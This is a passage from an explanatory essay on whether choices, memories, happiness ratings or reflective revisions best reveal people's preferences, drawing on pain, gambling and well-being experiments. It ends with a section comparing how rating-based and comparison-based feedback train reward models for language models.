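People also judge their own pain this way. Patients at a Toronto hospital rated their discomfort every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel that lasted 23 minutes on average. Their later ratings of the whole procedure correlated 0.67 with the average of the worst and last moments, and 0.03 with its length. In a trial of 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place about a minute longer for half of them. The extra minute was uncomfortable but, for many, less painful than what came before, and this group remembered the procedure as less bad. Anyone who asks for feedback after an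 outcome, including AI developers, may therefore learn how people remember it rather than how it felt.

### The cold-water experiment

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, tested whether these memories also affect choices. In a short trial, each of 32 male students held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In a long trial, he held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds and kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water gradually warmed to about 15°C. Half the students did the short trial first. On a meter running from 0 to 14, average discomfort in the long trial was 8.3 after 60 seconds and about 5.6 at the end, so the last 30 seconds still hurt.

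The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat. Twenty-two of the 32 (69%) chose the long one. Among the 21 whose discomfort had clearly eased towards the end, 17 chose it, compared with five of the other 11. When the researchers repeated the experiment without the meter, 24 of 37 students chose the long trial.

About half the students knew that the long trial had lasted longer. But most said the long trial had caused less discomfort overall, which can't be right, because it included all of the short trial. After comparing the durations, one student muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense."

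The experiment avoids most of the difficulties of measuring pain. We don't have to know how much worse a rating of 8 is than a 4, only that spending the last 30 seconds in the water was worse than taking the hand out and drying it. All the students took their hands out as soon as they were allowed to, which suggests that staying in was worse.

This is strong evidence that people can choose what is worse for them, but economists who give choice priority can accept it. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin say that people who choose between descriptions of the two trials almost always pick the short one, so the conflict is partly between two choices. And by Bernheim's definition, students made a mistake if they chose the long trial because they misjudged how much it had hurt.

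One might reply that a better memory is worth some extra pain, though none of the students gave this as a reason. The theory can also allow for it, since time spent remembering an event consists of moments too. If a patient would otherwise dread the next examination for months, an extra minute of mild discomfort could improve her total.

### Do people choose what makes them happier?

Choices about jobs and relationships depend on predictions as well as memories, and people predict their own feelings badly. In a 1992 experiment by Kahneman and Snell, people could not predict how their liking for ice cream, low-fat yoghurt or music would change when they ate or listened to it repeatedly for a week.

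In *Heads or Tails* (2016), the economist Steven Levitt looked for errors in much larger decisions. He set up a website where people who could not make up their minds could toss a virtual coin to decide. They tossed more than 22,000 coins, over questions such as whether to quit a job, end a relationship or grow a beard. Two months and six months later, Levitt asked them what they had done and how happy they were on a scale from 1 to 10.

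For important decisions, people who had made a change were about one point happier than those who had not. This alone doesn't show that the change made them happier, since people who are about to become happier for other reasons may also be more willing to change. But the coin toss was random, and for these decisions, people told to change were 11 percentage points more likely to do so than people told not to. Levitt could therefore estimate the effect of changing by dividing the difference in happiness between those two groups by the difference in the share who changed. For example, if the group told to change were 0.2 points happier on average, the estimated effect would be 0.2/0.11, or about 1.8 points.

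Estimated this way, making an important change raised happiness six months later by about one standard deviation, a large effect. The estimate after two months was positive but could have been due to chance, and changes in less important matters had no measurable effect. In the published version, Levitt (2021) adds that people assigned to change by the coin toss were also more satisfied with their decisions.

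If people were good at judging what would make them happy, those who were truly undecided should have done about equally well whether or not they made a change. Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about big changes. The estimate applies only to people whom a coin could sway, and Levitt recruited most participants through social media linked to Freakonomics, his popular blog and podcast. People who had followed the coin were also somewhat more likely to answer the later surveys. Friends named by some of the participants also rated those who made important changes as happier, but there were too few of these reports to check the estimate based on the coin.

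The study suggests that hesitation can leave people less happy. It provides less evidence on whether experience should overrule a firm choice, because the participants had not made one.

People may also knowingly choose the option they expect to make them less happy. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) gave 2,699 people pairs of imaginary options. In one pair, the first job paid $80,000 and allowed seven and a half hours of sleep a night, while the second paid $140,000 and allowed six. The researchers asked which option people would choose and which would make them happier, or more satisfied with life.

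People's choices matched their predictions of what would make them happier 83% of the time. When the two conflicted, they usually did so in the same direction. Among Cornell University students who expected one of the two jobs to make them happier, 23% chose the job with more money although they expected to be happier in the one with more sleep, and only 1% did the opposite. Conflicts were rare when students chose between an apple and an orange, and most common when they chose between following a passion and pursuing a practical career, where 35% chose the career although they thought the passion would make them happier.

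The students also said how each option would affect 11 other parts of their lives. Expected happiness was easily the best single predictor of what they chose, but a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status also mattered. Only 7% said that any conflict between their answers was a mistake, and 23% thought they would regret one. Weakness of will doesn't seem to explain the results either, because the researchers reached the same conclusions when they replaced people's choices with what people said they would want themselves to choose.

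These were imaginary choices and predicted feelings, so the study can't show how people would have felt afterwards. But Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues found a similar gap in a real decision. For *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?*, they surveyed 561 medical students just after the students had ranked the hospitals where they wanted to train. Features such as prestige had substantially different weights in the rankings than in the students' predictions of their own well-being. In both studies, answers about life satisfaction matched people's choices more closely than answers about feeling happy.

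### What does a 7 mean?

Levitt's results, like those of most research on happiness, depend on people using the scale in the same way at different times. Bernheim thinks this is a serious weakness because the numbers have no units. If someone treats the middle of the scale as "typical", an event that changes what is typical for her will also change what her numbers mean.

A colostomy is an operation that makes an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag. Most people say they would be extremely unhappy if they had one, but patients report being about as happy as everyone else. One explanation is that patients get used to it. Yet many would pay large sums to reverse the operation, which Bernheim takes as a sign that their reported happiness reflects a "new normal".

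Suppose a patient rates her happiness at 5 out of 7 before an operation and again a year later. She may feel the same as before, or she may feel worse and now use 5 for what she would once have called a 3. Bernheim argues that even with perfect data on such answers, researchers could not tell a change in feeling from a change in the meaning of the numbers without further assumptions.

Random assignment doesn't stop people from changing how they use the rating scale. Levitt's coin toss made the two groups alike at the start, but someone who leaves a bad marriage may then have a different idea of what counts as a 7. A friend's rating offers some protection, since the friend has not been through the same change.

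The patients may be as happy as they say, even though they want the operation reversed. They may feel as well as anyone and still want their old bodies back for other reasons, or they may wrongly expect a reversal to make them happier. The case is a problem for happiness ratings as a complete measure of well-being because the ratings either miss some unhappiness or leave out something else the patients value, though the case doesn't show which.

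Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin reply that feelings are no harder to measure than the sensation of heat. If someone puts each hand in a different pail of warm water, both hands will eventually feel neither hot nor cold, although one pail is still warmer. The temperature that feels neutral depends on what the hand is used to, but the neutral feeling is always the same. They think people can recognise a neutral mood too, which would give a scale of feelings a fixed zero.

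They also offer evidence that people use similar scales. For 53 of the colonoscopy patients, an observer, rather than the patient, estimated the discomfort every minute. The average of the observer's highest and last estimates correlated at 0.71 with the patients' own later ratings.

That is good evidence for pain during a short procedure, which an observer can see in a patient's face, but weaker support for comparing satisfaction with life before and after a divorce. A fixed zero isn't enough either. It can show that someone has gone from feeling good to feeling bad, but if both her answers are on the good side, it can't show whether a fall from 6 to 5 is a change in how she feels or in how she uses the numbers.

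Recent work tries to supply the missing assumptions. *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) adds calibration questions, which should have the same true answer for everyone, so any differences in people's answers should come from how they use the scale. Suppose Ann rates three such items 4, 5 and 6, while Ben rates them 3, 5 and 7. Both centre their answers on 5, but Ben spreads his twice as far, so his 7 means the same as Ann's 6.

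Kaiser, one of the reviewers in The Unjournal's *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025), a public review of an interim version of the paper, called the method a "major methodological innovation". Kaiser (2026) later listed four assumptions behind it. One is that a single shift and stretch can convert any person's answers into another's, as with Ann and Ben. Another is that people perceive the items in the calibration questions in the same way.

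Researchers could ask the colostomy patient such questions before and after her operation. If her answers to them stayed the same, her steady 5 would be better evidence that she feels as she did before. But the operation might change what she considers a normal level of happiness for herself without changing how she rates anything else, and the calibration questions would miss that change.

Another problem is that the steps on a scale may not be equal. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025), a working paper from Oxford's Wellbeing Research Centre, examines whether they are. Two people who both answer 5 have the same average as one who answers 3 and one who answers 7. But if going from 5 to 7 is a bigger improvement than going from 3 to 5, the second pair is happier on average. Levitt's estimate compares averages, so unequal steps could make it too high or too low.

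### Weighing one moment against another

Even a perfect record of someone's feelings would only list how they felt at each moment. Bernheim points out that researchers who message people at random times to ask how they feel learn nothing about how to combine the answers. A woman who dreads Monday's operation can report the dread on Sunday and the pain on Monday, but she doesn't feel at either moment how much one should count against the other. Weighing them requires a judgement, and Bernheim sees no clear way to ask for it except as a choice.

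Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin answer with a proof. They assume three things about total utility:

1. Adding a stretch of neutral time to an episode doesn't change its total.
2. Making any moment better never lowers the total.
3. Replacing part of an episode with something that has a higher total raises the total of the whole.

Together with a technical condition, these imply that people should compare episodes by

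∫ v(u(t)) dt,

where v never falls as the feeling improves and v(0) = 0. The order of the moments then makes no difference. A minute of pain counts the same whether it comes first or last, today or in ten years.

The proof leaves v unspecified, and the choice of v can determine which of two pains counts as worse. Compare one minute of pain at level 8 with three minutes at level 4. If v leaves the ratings as they are, the totals are 8 and 12, so the longer pain is worse. If v squares the size of each rating, the totals are 64 and 48, so the shorter pain is worse. A fourth assumption leads to the plain sum, but it requires a scale with equal steps, and the doubts about scales are about whether the steps are equal.

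The third assumption is also open to dispute, because someone might prefer a life that begins badly and improves to one with the same moments in reverse. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin can reply that if decline is disappointing, the disappointment will make the later moments worse and lower the total. That reply accounts for everything the person feels, but she may also care about the course of her life in a way that doesn't affect how she feels at any moment.

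They ignore order and date because a total, unlike a decision, isn't made from any particular point in time. People making decisions tend to give too much weight to what comes soon, which favours habits that are pleasant now and harmful later. This is a good argument against impatience, but it doesn't show that someone who wants her life to improve is mistaken.

In the cold-water experiment, the first two assumptions are enough to show that 30 more seconds of pain can't improve the total, whatever v is and whatever order the moments come in. Levitt's participants faced a harder comparison. Someone who leaves a job may have three anxious months followed by years of more interesting work, and weighing one against the other requires a rule that the momentary reports don't provide.

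### When feeling isn't the point

Philosophers have long objected that people care about more than how they feel. In 1974, Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, and suggested that many would refuse to plug in. Benjamin and colleagues found the same attitude when they asked some students whether they would rather live in a world with or without the freedoms that women have gained in recent decades. Some chose the world in which they expected to be less happy, and most of those students chose the one with the freedoms.

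Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin accept the point and apply their theory only where "a separate value judgment designates experienced utility as a relevant criterion". This limit makes the theory much easier to defend, but it also means that experience can't overrule a choice unless someone first decides that feeling is what matters in the case at hand.

If the person herself decides what her choice should be judged by, her later experience shows whether she chose well by her own standard. The man with the toasters presumably wants breakfast without a shock, and the students with their hands in cold water wanted less pain. But if the student who picks a practical career for her family's sake expected to be less happy and accepted that, evidence that she will be less happy doesn't count against her choice. To overrule her, someone would have to argue that happiness is all that is good for her, which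 no measurement of her happiness can establish.

It may be wrong to interfere with a choice even when it clearly fails to get someone what they want. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin reject the argument that people should be left alone because they know what is good for them, but say they are not defending paternalism. They think freedom and the danger that power will be abused are better reasons to leave people alone.

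Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues describe a harder case for doctors. A doctor could add a few minutes of milder pain to the end of a procedure just so that patients remember it as less unpleasant. Few patients would agree to this if the doctor explained it beforehand. But patients who had been through both versions would generally choose to repeat the longer one. Experience of both options normally makes a choice more trustworthy, but these patients would be relying on an inaccurate memory of the pain.

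## Can people settle the conflict by thinking again?

A patient who would repeat the longer colonoscopy might change her mind if a doctor showed her the minute-by-minute ratings she gave. Many philosophers and some economists think the answer she would give then should count for more than her initial choice or rating. For preference reversals, this would mean showing people that their answers conflict and going by whichever answer they keep.

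### Informed preferences

John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show in their behaviour from what he called their true preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. In 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a similar test, under which a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person brings the relevant facts to mind vividly and repeatedly. For example, a smoker may know the statistics on lung cancer for years but lose her desire for cigarettes only after picturing the disease each time she wants one.

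Neither test gives choices priority over ratings or stated prices. Suppose the woman who chose the safe bet but priced the long shot at $15 reconsiders after seeing the conflict. If she switches to the long shot and keeps her prices, then her prices were the better guide to her informed preference. Her choice was the better guide if she sticks with it and lowers the $15. She could also give her considered answer as a rating, by scoring both bets again with the odds and her earlier answers in front of her.

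Bernheim's definition of a mistake may not cover her case, because she may have understood both bets and only failed to notice that her answers conflict. Harsanyi's test does cover it, because it requires careful reasoning as well as knowledge of the facts.

Nobody knows everything or reasons perfectly, so researchers can only approximate these conditions. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) assume that preferences deserve more weight the closer the conditions are to the ideal, but they acknowledge that this may be false. For example, a patient who reads about a drug's side effects but not its benefits knows more than before, but may make a worse decision.

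### A student who kept both answers

After their roulette experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed the 11 students, out of 14, who had chosen a safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. The interviewer pointed out the inconsistency and urged them to change something. Six did so after a little persuasion, three more did so only after hearing how a money pump would take their points, and two refused. Lichtenstein and Slovic did not report whether the nine who made changes revised their choices or their prices.

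A recording of the interview with one of them survives. The interview took place in May 1968 and lasted half an hour, according to Decision Research's *Interview Conducted by Dr. Sarah Lichtenstein*. Three times, the student had chosen a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600, with a small loss if either bet failed. His final prices were 400 points for the safe bet and 550 for the long shot.

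In the transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic prepared, the participant gives a reason for each answer. He chose the safe bet because he was almost certain to win. He priced the long shot at about a third of its prize because he had about a one-in-three chance of winning it. He said he would have bid more for the safe bet, but it couldn't pay more than 400.

Lichtenstein then took him through the trades. She would sell him the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet and buy that back for 401. "I'm losing money," he said before she had finished. He agreed that his answers didn't fit together and considered lowering his price for the long shot. But he would have had to lower it to 399, and he wouldn't have sold the bet for that. He then considered changing his choice, but he would still be happier playing the safe bet. Lichtenstein told him that she could push him no further "short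 of actually insulting you".

This student knew the odds and followed the argument, and he still stood by both answers. If researchers use whichever answer survives reflection, they get no result for him. Ferreira, in *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences*, counts inconsistent preferences as mistakes only when people disown them rather than identify with them. By that standard the student made no mistake. But half an hour of pressure from an experimenter is not the calm reflection that Harsanyi had in mind, and some people defend their answers more stubbornly when pressed.

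Ordóñez, Mellers and colleagues (1995), in *Are preference reversals reduced when made explicit?*, had people give two kinds of answer about each pair of gambles before moving on to the next pair, so they could see any conflict for themselves. With no money at stake, reversals became only slightly less common. In another condition, the researchers drew one pair at random. People whose two answers about that pair agreed played the gamble they preferred, and the experimenter picked the gamble for everyone else. Systematic reversals then disappeared for two of the three combinations of answer types but continued, at a lower rate, between attractiveness ratings and selling prices.

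The two rankings seemed to merge, which suggests that people adjusted both answers rather than keeping one. The payment rule also rewarded agreement itself, because people could pick their own gamble only if their answers matched, whether or not they had decided which answer was right. But when Mellers, Chang and colleagues paid people to rank gambles identically in different tasks in an earlier study, *Preferences, Prices, and Ratings in Risky Decision Making*, the reversals persisted, so seeing the two answers together probably helped.

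### Losing money until the answers agree

Other experimenters carried out the trades that Lichtenstein had only described. Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien did so in 1985 and still observed reversals, according to Slovic. Chu and Chu had more success in reducing reversals in 1990. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) report in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* that people who lost money in such trades soon learned to give answers that nobody could exploit, and then did the same with new pairs of bets.

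In 2003 Cherry, Crocker and Shogren found that people also applied the lesson to imaginary bets on experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear, where inconsistency cost them nothing. They did so mainly by putting lower values on the long shot. In 2007 Cherry and Shogren got the same effects just by teaching people about money pumps with made-up examples.

In these experiments people mostly changed their prices rather than their choices, which seems to support choice as the measure of preference. But they may have lowered their prices only because that was the obvious way to stop losing money. The woman with the $15 price could protect herself just as well by refusing to swap the long shot for the safe bet, but she notices instead that she paid $15 and got $7 back. People who had been through a money pump also put lower values on other unlikely prizes, outside any preference reversal task. They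 may have realised that they had been overvaluing small chances, or learned that naming a high price is risky.

Loomes and colleagues add that hardly anyone meets a money pump outside a confidence trick. People avoid confidence tricks by following simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers, which don't require consistent preferences.

Mistakes have less direct consequences in an ordinary market. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, had people value bets in a repeated auction. In this kind of selling auction, whoever asks the lowest price sells at the second-lowest price, so sellers do best by asking for the least they would accept. In the first round people showed the usual reversals, with or without money at stake. After five rounds their bids generally agreed with their choices, and the usual reversals were no more common than the opposite kind.

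Grether and Cox also had people price bets individually, using the procedure of Becker, DeGroot and Marschak. The results were similar to the auction's in the first round but different by the fifth. Repetition therefore can't be the whole explanation, and something about the auction must have mattered. (In both settings, tasks based on choosing produced fewer reversals than tasks based on pricing.)

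People may have copied the market price. Suppose five people ask $6, $8, $12, $15 and $20 for a long shot, and the auction price is $8. If they take that price as a hint about what the bet is worth and move towards it, three of them will lower their prices, some by a lot. For a safe bet that pays at most $10, they might ask between $6.50 and $8.50, so nobody would change their price much. Over several rounds, the long shot's price falls much further than the safe bet's, and reversals become rarer even though nobody has thought harder about either bet.

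Loomes and colleagues call this a shaping effect and note that it appeared in Grether and Cox's data, where participants tended to ask less after seeing lower prices. Knetsch, Tang and Thaler showed a similar effect with coffee mugs in 2001. In their auctions among ten people, buyers' offers rose over time and sellers' fell when the second-ranked offer set the price. The opposite happened when the ninth-ranked offer set it.

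Loomes and colleagues then ran their own repeated markets, without money pumps and with controls for shaping. As people gained experience, the gap between buying and selling prices shrank, but preference reversals did not become less common. This makes it doubtful that markets simply help people discover what they preferred all along.

Kim and Hoffman (2015) let people watch the lotteries being played before making any decisions. They then named selling prices consistent with their choices. They had no losses to avoid, and seeing a long shot fail repeatedly is close to the vivid information that Brandt wanted people to have. This is better evidence against the usual prices than a money pump can provide. But watching can also mislead people. If a bet wins one time in twelve, ten plays will all lose about 42% of the time, and someone who sees that may price the bet too low.

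### When choices give way

Choices can also change on reflection. The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped found modern decision theory, once made two choices between gambles that together broke one of his own axioms. After setting out the problem differently, he changed one of the choices, and wrote in 1954 that he had "corrected an error".

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether other people would do the same. They first asked 110 people, mostly students, whether they wanted to follow each of six general rules. One rule, transitivity, requires someone who picks A over B and B over C to also pick A over C. Accepting a rule had consequences because the researchers might later use it to choose for that person. People accepted the rules about 85% of the time.

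When people chose between lotteries, those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who had rejected it. Nielsen and Rehbeck then showed people each rule they had accepted next to the choices that broke it. They could drop the rule, change their choices, do both or leave everything as it was.

To check whether people would accept any rule they were offered, the researchers also offered the opposite of each rule. The opposite of transitivity, for example, requires someone who picks A over B and B over C to pick C over A. People accepted the opposite rules only about 10% of the time. In a later online experiment with 500 people, the researchers tested only independence and its opposite. Independence implies that someone who prefers A to B should also prefer a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C.

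The table shows what people did when their choices broke a rule they had accepted, as a percentage of all such conflicts.

| Rule | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six rules, laboratory | 47 | 13 | 37 | 3 |
| Their opposites, laboratory | 20 | 35 | 33 | 11 |
| Independence, online | 31 | 24 | 40 | 5 |
| Its opposite, online | 31 | 22 | 41 | 6 |

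In the laboratory, people mostly changed their choices to fit the sensible rules and dropped the silly ones. For transitivity, they changed their choices in 66% of conflicts and dropped the rule in 5%. The online results are much less encouraging, because people were just as willing to change their choices to fit the opposite of independence as to fit independence. Nielsen and Rehbeck don't find this surprising, because answers were noisier online. People in the laboratory had also treated independence and its opposite more alike than they treated some other rules and their opposites.

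They also gave the online participants puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. People who scored below average were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence as to drop independence (36% against 17%). Those who scored above average did the two about equally often (27% against 30%). If revised answers deserve more weight because they come from careful reasoning, these results provide little evidence that choices that violate independence are mistakes.

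Some people who leave a conflict unresolved may just be tired. In a version of the laboratory experiment that charged people $1 to reject a rule, they left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first chance to revise and 65% at the last.

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball studied conflicts between choices about imaginary retirement investments. They showed 596 Cornell students the same decision in several forms, for example as a gamble in two stages and as a single gamble with the same overall odds. When a student's choices differed, the researchers put the two decisions on one screen, asked whether it made sense to choose differently, and let the student revise. Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students repeated the whole procedure.

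Those 237 people revised 46.0% of the pairs in which their original choices conflicted. By the end of the second session, the share of possible inconsistencies between forms had fallen from 22.4% to 8.4%, and the share of possible circular choices from 38.1% to 5.3%. Benjamin and colleagues found no sign that people became more or less cautious overall, though their estimates were imprecise.

One kind of inconsistency was as common after students reconsidered as before. Some students chose differently when the screen also showed, greyed out, what could have happened earlier but did not. These students may really care about what might have been. An investor who has narrowly missed a large gain could want to take a different risk from one who never had the chance, even if both now have the same money and options.

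None of these revisions involved a conflict between a choice and a stated price, so they can't show which one people would keep in a preference reversal. But they show that people often revise their choices when they see how those choices fit with their other choices, or with a rule they accept. An economist who wants to go by considered preferences can't assume that people's first choices reveal them.

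### Pleasing the experimenter

Benjamin and colleagues regard the pressure to please the researchers as the main limitation of such experiments, because asking someone about a pair of answers suggests that something is wrong with the answers. To weaken this hint, they also asked about pairs that were already consistent, which made up about half of the total. People revised only 1.9% of the consistent pairs, which shows that they weren't changing answers merely because they had been asked about them. However, they could still see which pairs conflicted and guess that the researchers disapproved.

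The opposite rules in the laboratory are a better check, since someone eager to please should have accepted those too. Nielsen and Rehbeck also cite a 1974 study in which Slovic and Tversky explained people's violations to them and gave arguments for and against. Few people changed their answers.

The pressure can also favour one of the two answers. In the 1968 interview, Lichtenstein suggested that the student lower his price, while the student himself thought of changing his choice. An interviewer who questioned the choice first might have had more success in changing it. Researchers still disagree about how much to explain. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes introducing people to abstract rules and confronting them with arguments about their own decisions, and notes that both approaches involve some "education" or "preaching".

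### Is revising just another way of asking?

Even without any pressure, people's revised answers depend on what the screen shows and in what order. Bernheim and Rangel made this objection to letting people say which of their choices should count. It isn't obvious why revised answers should have special authority if choices and stated prices have none.

A defender of reflection can reply that revising only adds information. The student chose before he had named a price, and he wasn't thinking about that choice when he named one. In the interview he could consider both. Another student explained that his assessment of the long shot had changed when he priced it because "it wasn't being compared with something". Someone who knows why his answers differ can better decide which to keep.

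Researchers could test this reply by starting some people with the choice and others with the price. If both groups reached the same answer, the order of the questions would not explain it. If each group kept the answer it started with, revising would have the same problem as the methods it was meant to judge between. Benjamin and colleagues had people reconsider several times in a session and found no sign that answers swung back and forth. This is somewhat reassuring, but they always presented the conflicts in much the same way.

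### When giving reasons makes a choice worse

In 1993 the psychologist Timothy Wilson and colleagues let students choose a poster to take home. Before choosing, some of them wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. These students were more likely than the others to take a humorous poster instead of a reproduction of a painting. A few weeks later, they were also less satisfied with their posters than the students who had simply chosen. A likely explanation is that people find it easier to say what is good about a joke than what is good about a Monet, and give too much weight to whatever they can put into words.

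This challenges the assumption that more thought always improves a preference. One reply is that satisfaction weeks later is a different standard from approval on reflection, and the claim that it matters more needs an argument. It probably does matter more for a poster on a bedroom wall. Another reply is that writing down reasons is only one way of thinking again. Brandt would have had the students imagine living with each poster, which might have led them back to the Monet. When people compare bets, the facts they need are mostly numbers, so they lose less by putting their thoughts into words.

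Asking for reasons may favour the choice in a preference reversal. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic suggested that when people choose, they already lean towards the option that is easiest to justify, such as the cleaner beach. If a researcher then asks them which answer they want to keep and why, the choice has an advantage, because "I'm almost certain to win" is easier to defend than a price of 550 points.

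## Do ratings and comparisons teach a reward model different things?

Developers train language models on feedback partly by building a reward model, a function that learns to score answers as raters would. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly. The reward model can learn from ratings of single answers or from comparisons between two answers. Each kind of feedback has its own loss, a formula that measures how badly the reward model's scores fit that feedback.

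For ratings, the usual loss is squared error. If a rater gives answer A a rating of a, and the reward model gives it a score of r(A), the loss is

(r(A) − a)².

Developers often rescale the ratings before training, for example from 1–7 to 0–1. If one rater gives an answer a 3 and another gives it a 7, a score of 5 minimizes the total loss, so the reward model learns the average rating.

For comparisons, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model. It puts the probability that A beats B at σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), the same formula that economists use for noisy choices between bets. When a rater prefers A to B, the loss is

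−log σ(r(A) − r(B)).

When A wins a comparison, the loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if A's score is higher by 2, and 2.13 if it is lower by 2, so training pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down. If A wins only 60% of the time, the total loss is smallest when A's score is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, so the reward model learns how often answers win.

Ratings and comparisons can rank the same answers differently even if every rater is consistent. Suppose six of ten raters give answer A a 6 and answer B a 5, the other four give A a 1 and B a 7, and each rater prefers the answer they scored higher. A wins 60% of the comparisons, so a model trained on comparisons scores A higher. But B has the higher average rating, 5.8 against 4.0, so a model trained on ratings scores B higher. A might be a joke that most people like slightly better but others find offensive.

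Comparisons leave out how much the four raters disliked A. Ratings include it, but their average is a fair summary only if a gap of six points means the same to everyone. The four may just tend to use the ends of the scale, a problem that also affects happiness ratings.

### What comparisons leave out

Whitfill and Slocum show in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) that strength of preference matters even when only one person's preferences count. In their example, one version of a chatbot corrects a dangerous medical error in one answer, and another improves the style of two other answers. The second version wins two comparisons out of three, but the medical correction matters far more.

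Their proof generalises the example. Suppose two developers agree about which answer is better for every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter most, so one prefers the first version of the chatbot and the other prefers the second. Their comparisons are identical, so any training method that uses only comparisons must give them both the same version, and one of them gets the version they didn't prefer.

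The Bradley–Terry model is meant to estimate how strongly people prefer one answer to another from how often each wins. Whitfill and Slocum object that nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and nearly everyone will prefer correct medical advice to dangerous advice. The model would treat the two improvements as equally large. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair of answers, which isn't enough to show how often each would win. A reward model can estimate this by pooling similar pairs, but it would still overrate the importance of fixing the spelling mistake.

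In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) ask when the Bradley–Terry model can describe a set of comparisons. It can do so only if the odds multiply. For example, if A beats B three times for every loss, and B beats C twice for every loss, A has to beat C six times for every loss, or about 86% of the time.

Raters' choices may not fit any single set of scores. Training then finds the scores that fit them most closely, and pairs that raters compared more often count for more. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and C beats A 70% of the time. If raters compared each pair equally often, all three answers get the same score. If they compared A and B much more often than the other pairs, A scores higher than B. The reward model's scores then depend on how often the developer chose to show each pair.

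The way a developer produces the answers matters too. Suppose she pairs answers from a strong model with answers from a weak one and always marks the strong model's answer as the winner. The Bradley–Terry model fits these data perfectly. But Pukdee and colleagues prove that the score of an answer is then

log(p₊ / p₋),

where p₊ is the probability that the strong model writes it and p₋ the probability that the weak model does. If the strong model happens to use more bullet points, bullet points will raise the score, whether or not anyone prefers them.

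Comparisons also don't show whether either answer is good. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of the predicted comparisons, so the scores have no natural zero. This doesn't matter if the only aim is to choose the best of several answers, but marking a student's work requires an absolute score. That is why *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a test of how well AI models grade mathematics, has them score one solution at a time.

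### When people give both kinds of feedback

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings and comparisons of the same answers, all written by Alpaca-7B, a small language model. People judged 500 pairs and GPT-3.5 judged about 42,000. Ratings ran from 1 to 7, and judges comparing two answers could call them equal. The table shows how the ratings compare with the comparisons, as percentages of all pairs.

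| | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tied in both | 13.3 | 27.7 |
| Tied in ratings only | 27.5 | 29.7 |
| Tied in comparisons only | 17.5 | 19.4 |
| Same answer ahead in both | 27.3 | 14.3 |
| Different answers ahead | 14.2 | 8.9 |

Bansal and colleagues report that ratings and comparisons disagreed in about 60% of pairs. In most of these disagreements, one mode gave a tie and the other a preference. People favoured an answer in both modes in 41.5% of all pairs. They favoured different answers in 14.2% of all pairs, or about 34% of those with a preference in both modes. For GPT-3.5, the latter figure was 38%.

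Even 34% is a lot, but people would often have disagreed without any change of response mode. An individual's comparisons agreed with the majority view of three other people only 62.7% of the time, with half credit when just one side called the answers equal. The inconsistent pairs also tended to be closer in quality, as expected if random error caused many of the reversals.

With gambles, the best evidence that reversals weren't random error was that one kind was much more common than the other. The examples from this study don't show such a pattern. In one, people rated the denser answer higher but preferred accuracy when comparing. In another, people preferred the denser answer when comparing but gave it a lower rating.

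Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new prompts, Alpaca generated 64 answers and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. People judged whether the selected answers beat those of an OpenAI model. The table shows the gain in win rate, in percentage points, over picking one of Alpaca's answers at random.

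| | Judged by comparisons | Judged by ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on comparisons | 11.2 | 4.3 |
| Trained on ratings | 5.3 | 5.0 |

Each kind of training looked better when people judged the results by the method used in that training. Training on comparisons won by 5.9 points when people compared answers but lost by only 0.7 when they rated them, and the smaller difference could easily be chance. A developer with no other evidence would therefore have had some reason to train on comparisons.

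### Matching the two more closely

Ratings and comparisons agreed much better when the same people gave both for the same answers. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) showed raters two answers, had them rate each from 1 to 5, and then asked which was better and by how much (slightly better, better or much better). The raters' preferences closely followed the difference between their helpfulness ratings (a correlation of 0.90). Seeing both answers while rating them probably helped, since the ratings were then partly comparisons too.

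Comparisons revealed differences that the ratings did not. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, raters consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A five-point scale may be too coarse to show small differences.

Wang and colleagues used these data to train reward models and tested them on RewardBench, a collection of prompts with a better and a worse answer. The model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 out of 100, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry model scored 91.5. They then multiplied the loss for each comparison by the strength of the preference, m, which was 1, 2 or 3:

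−m log σ(r(A) − r(B)).

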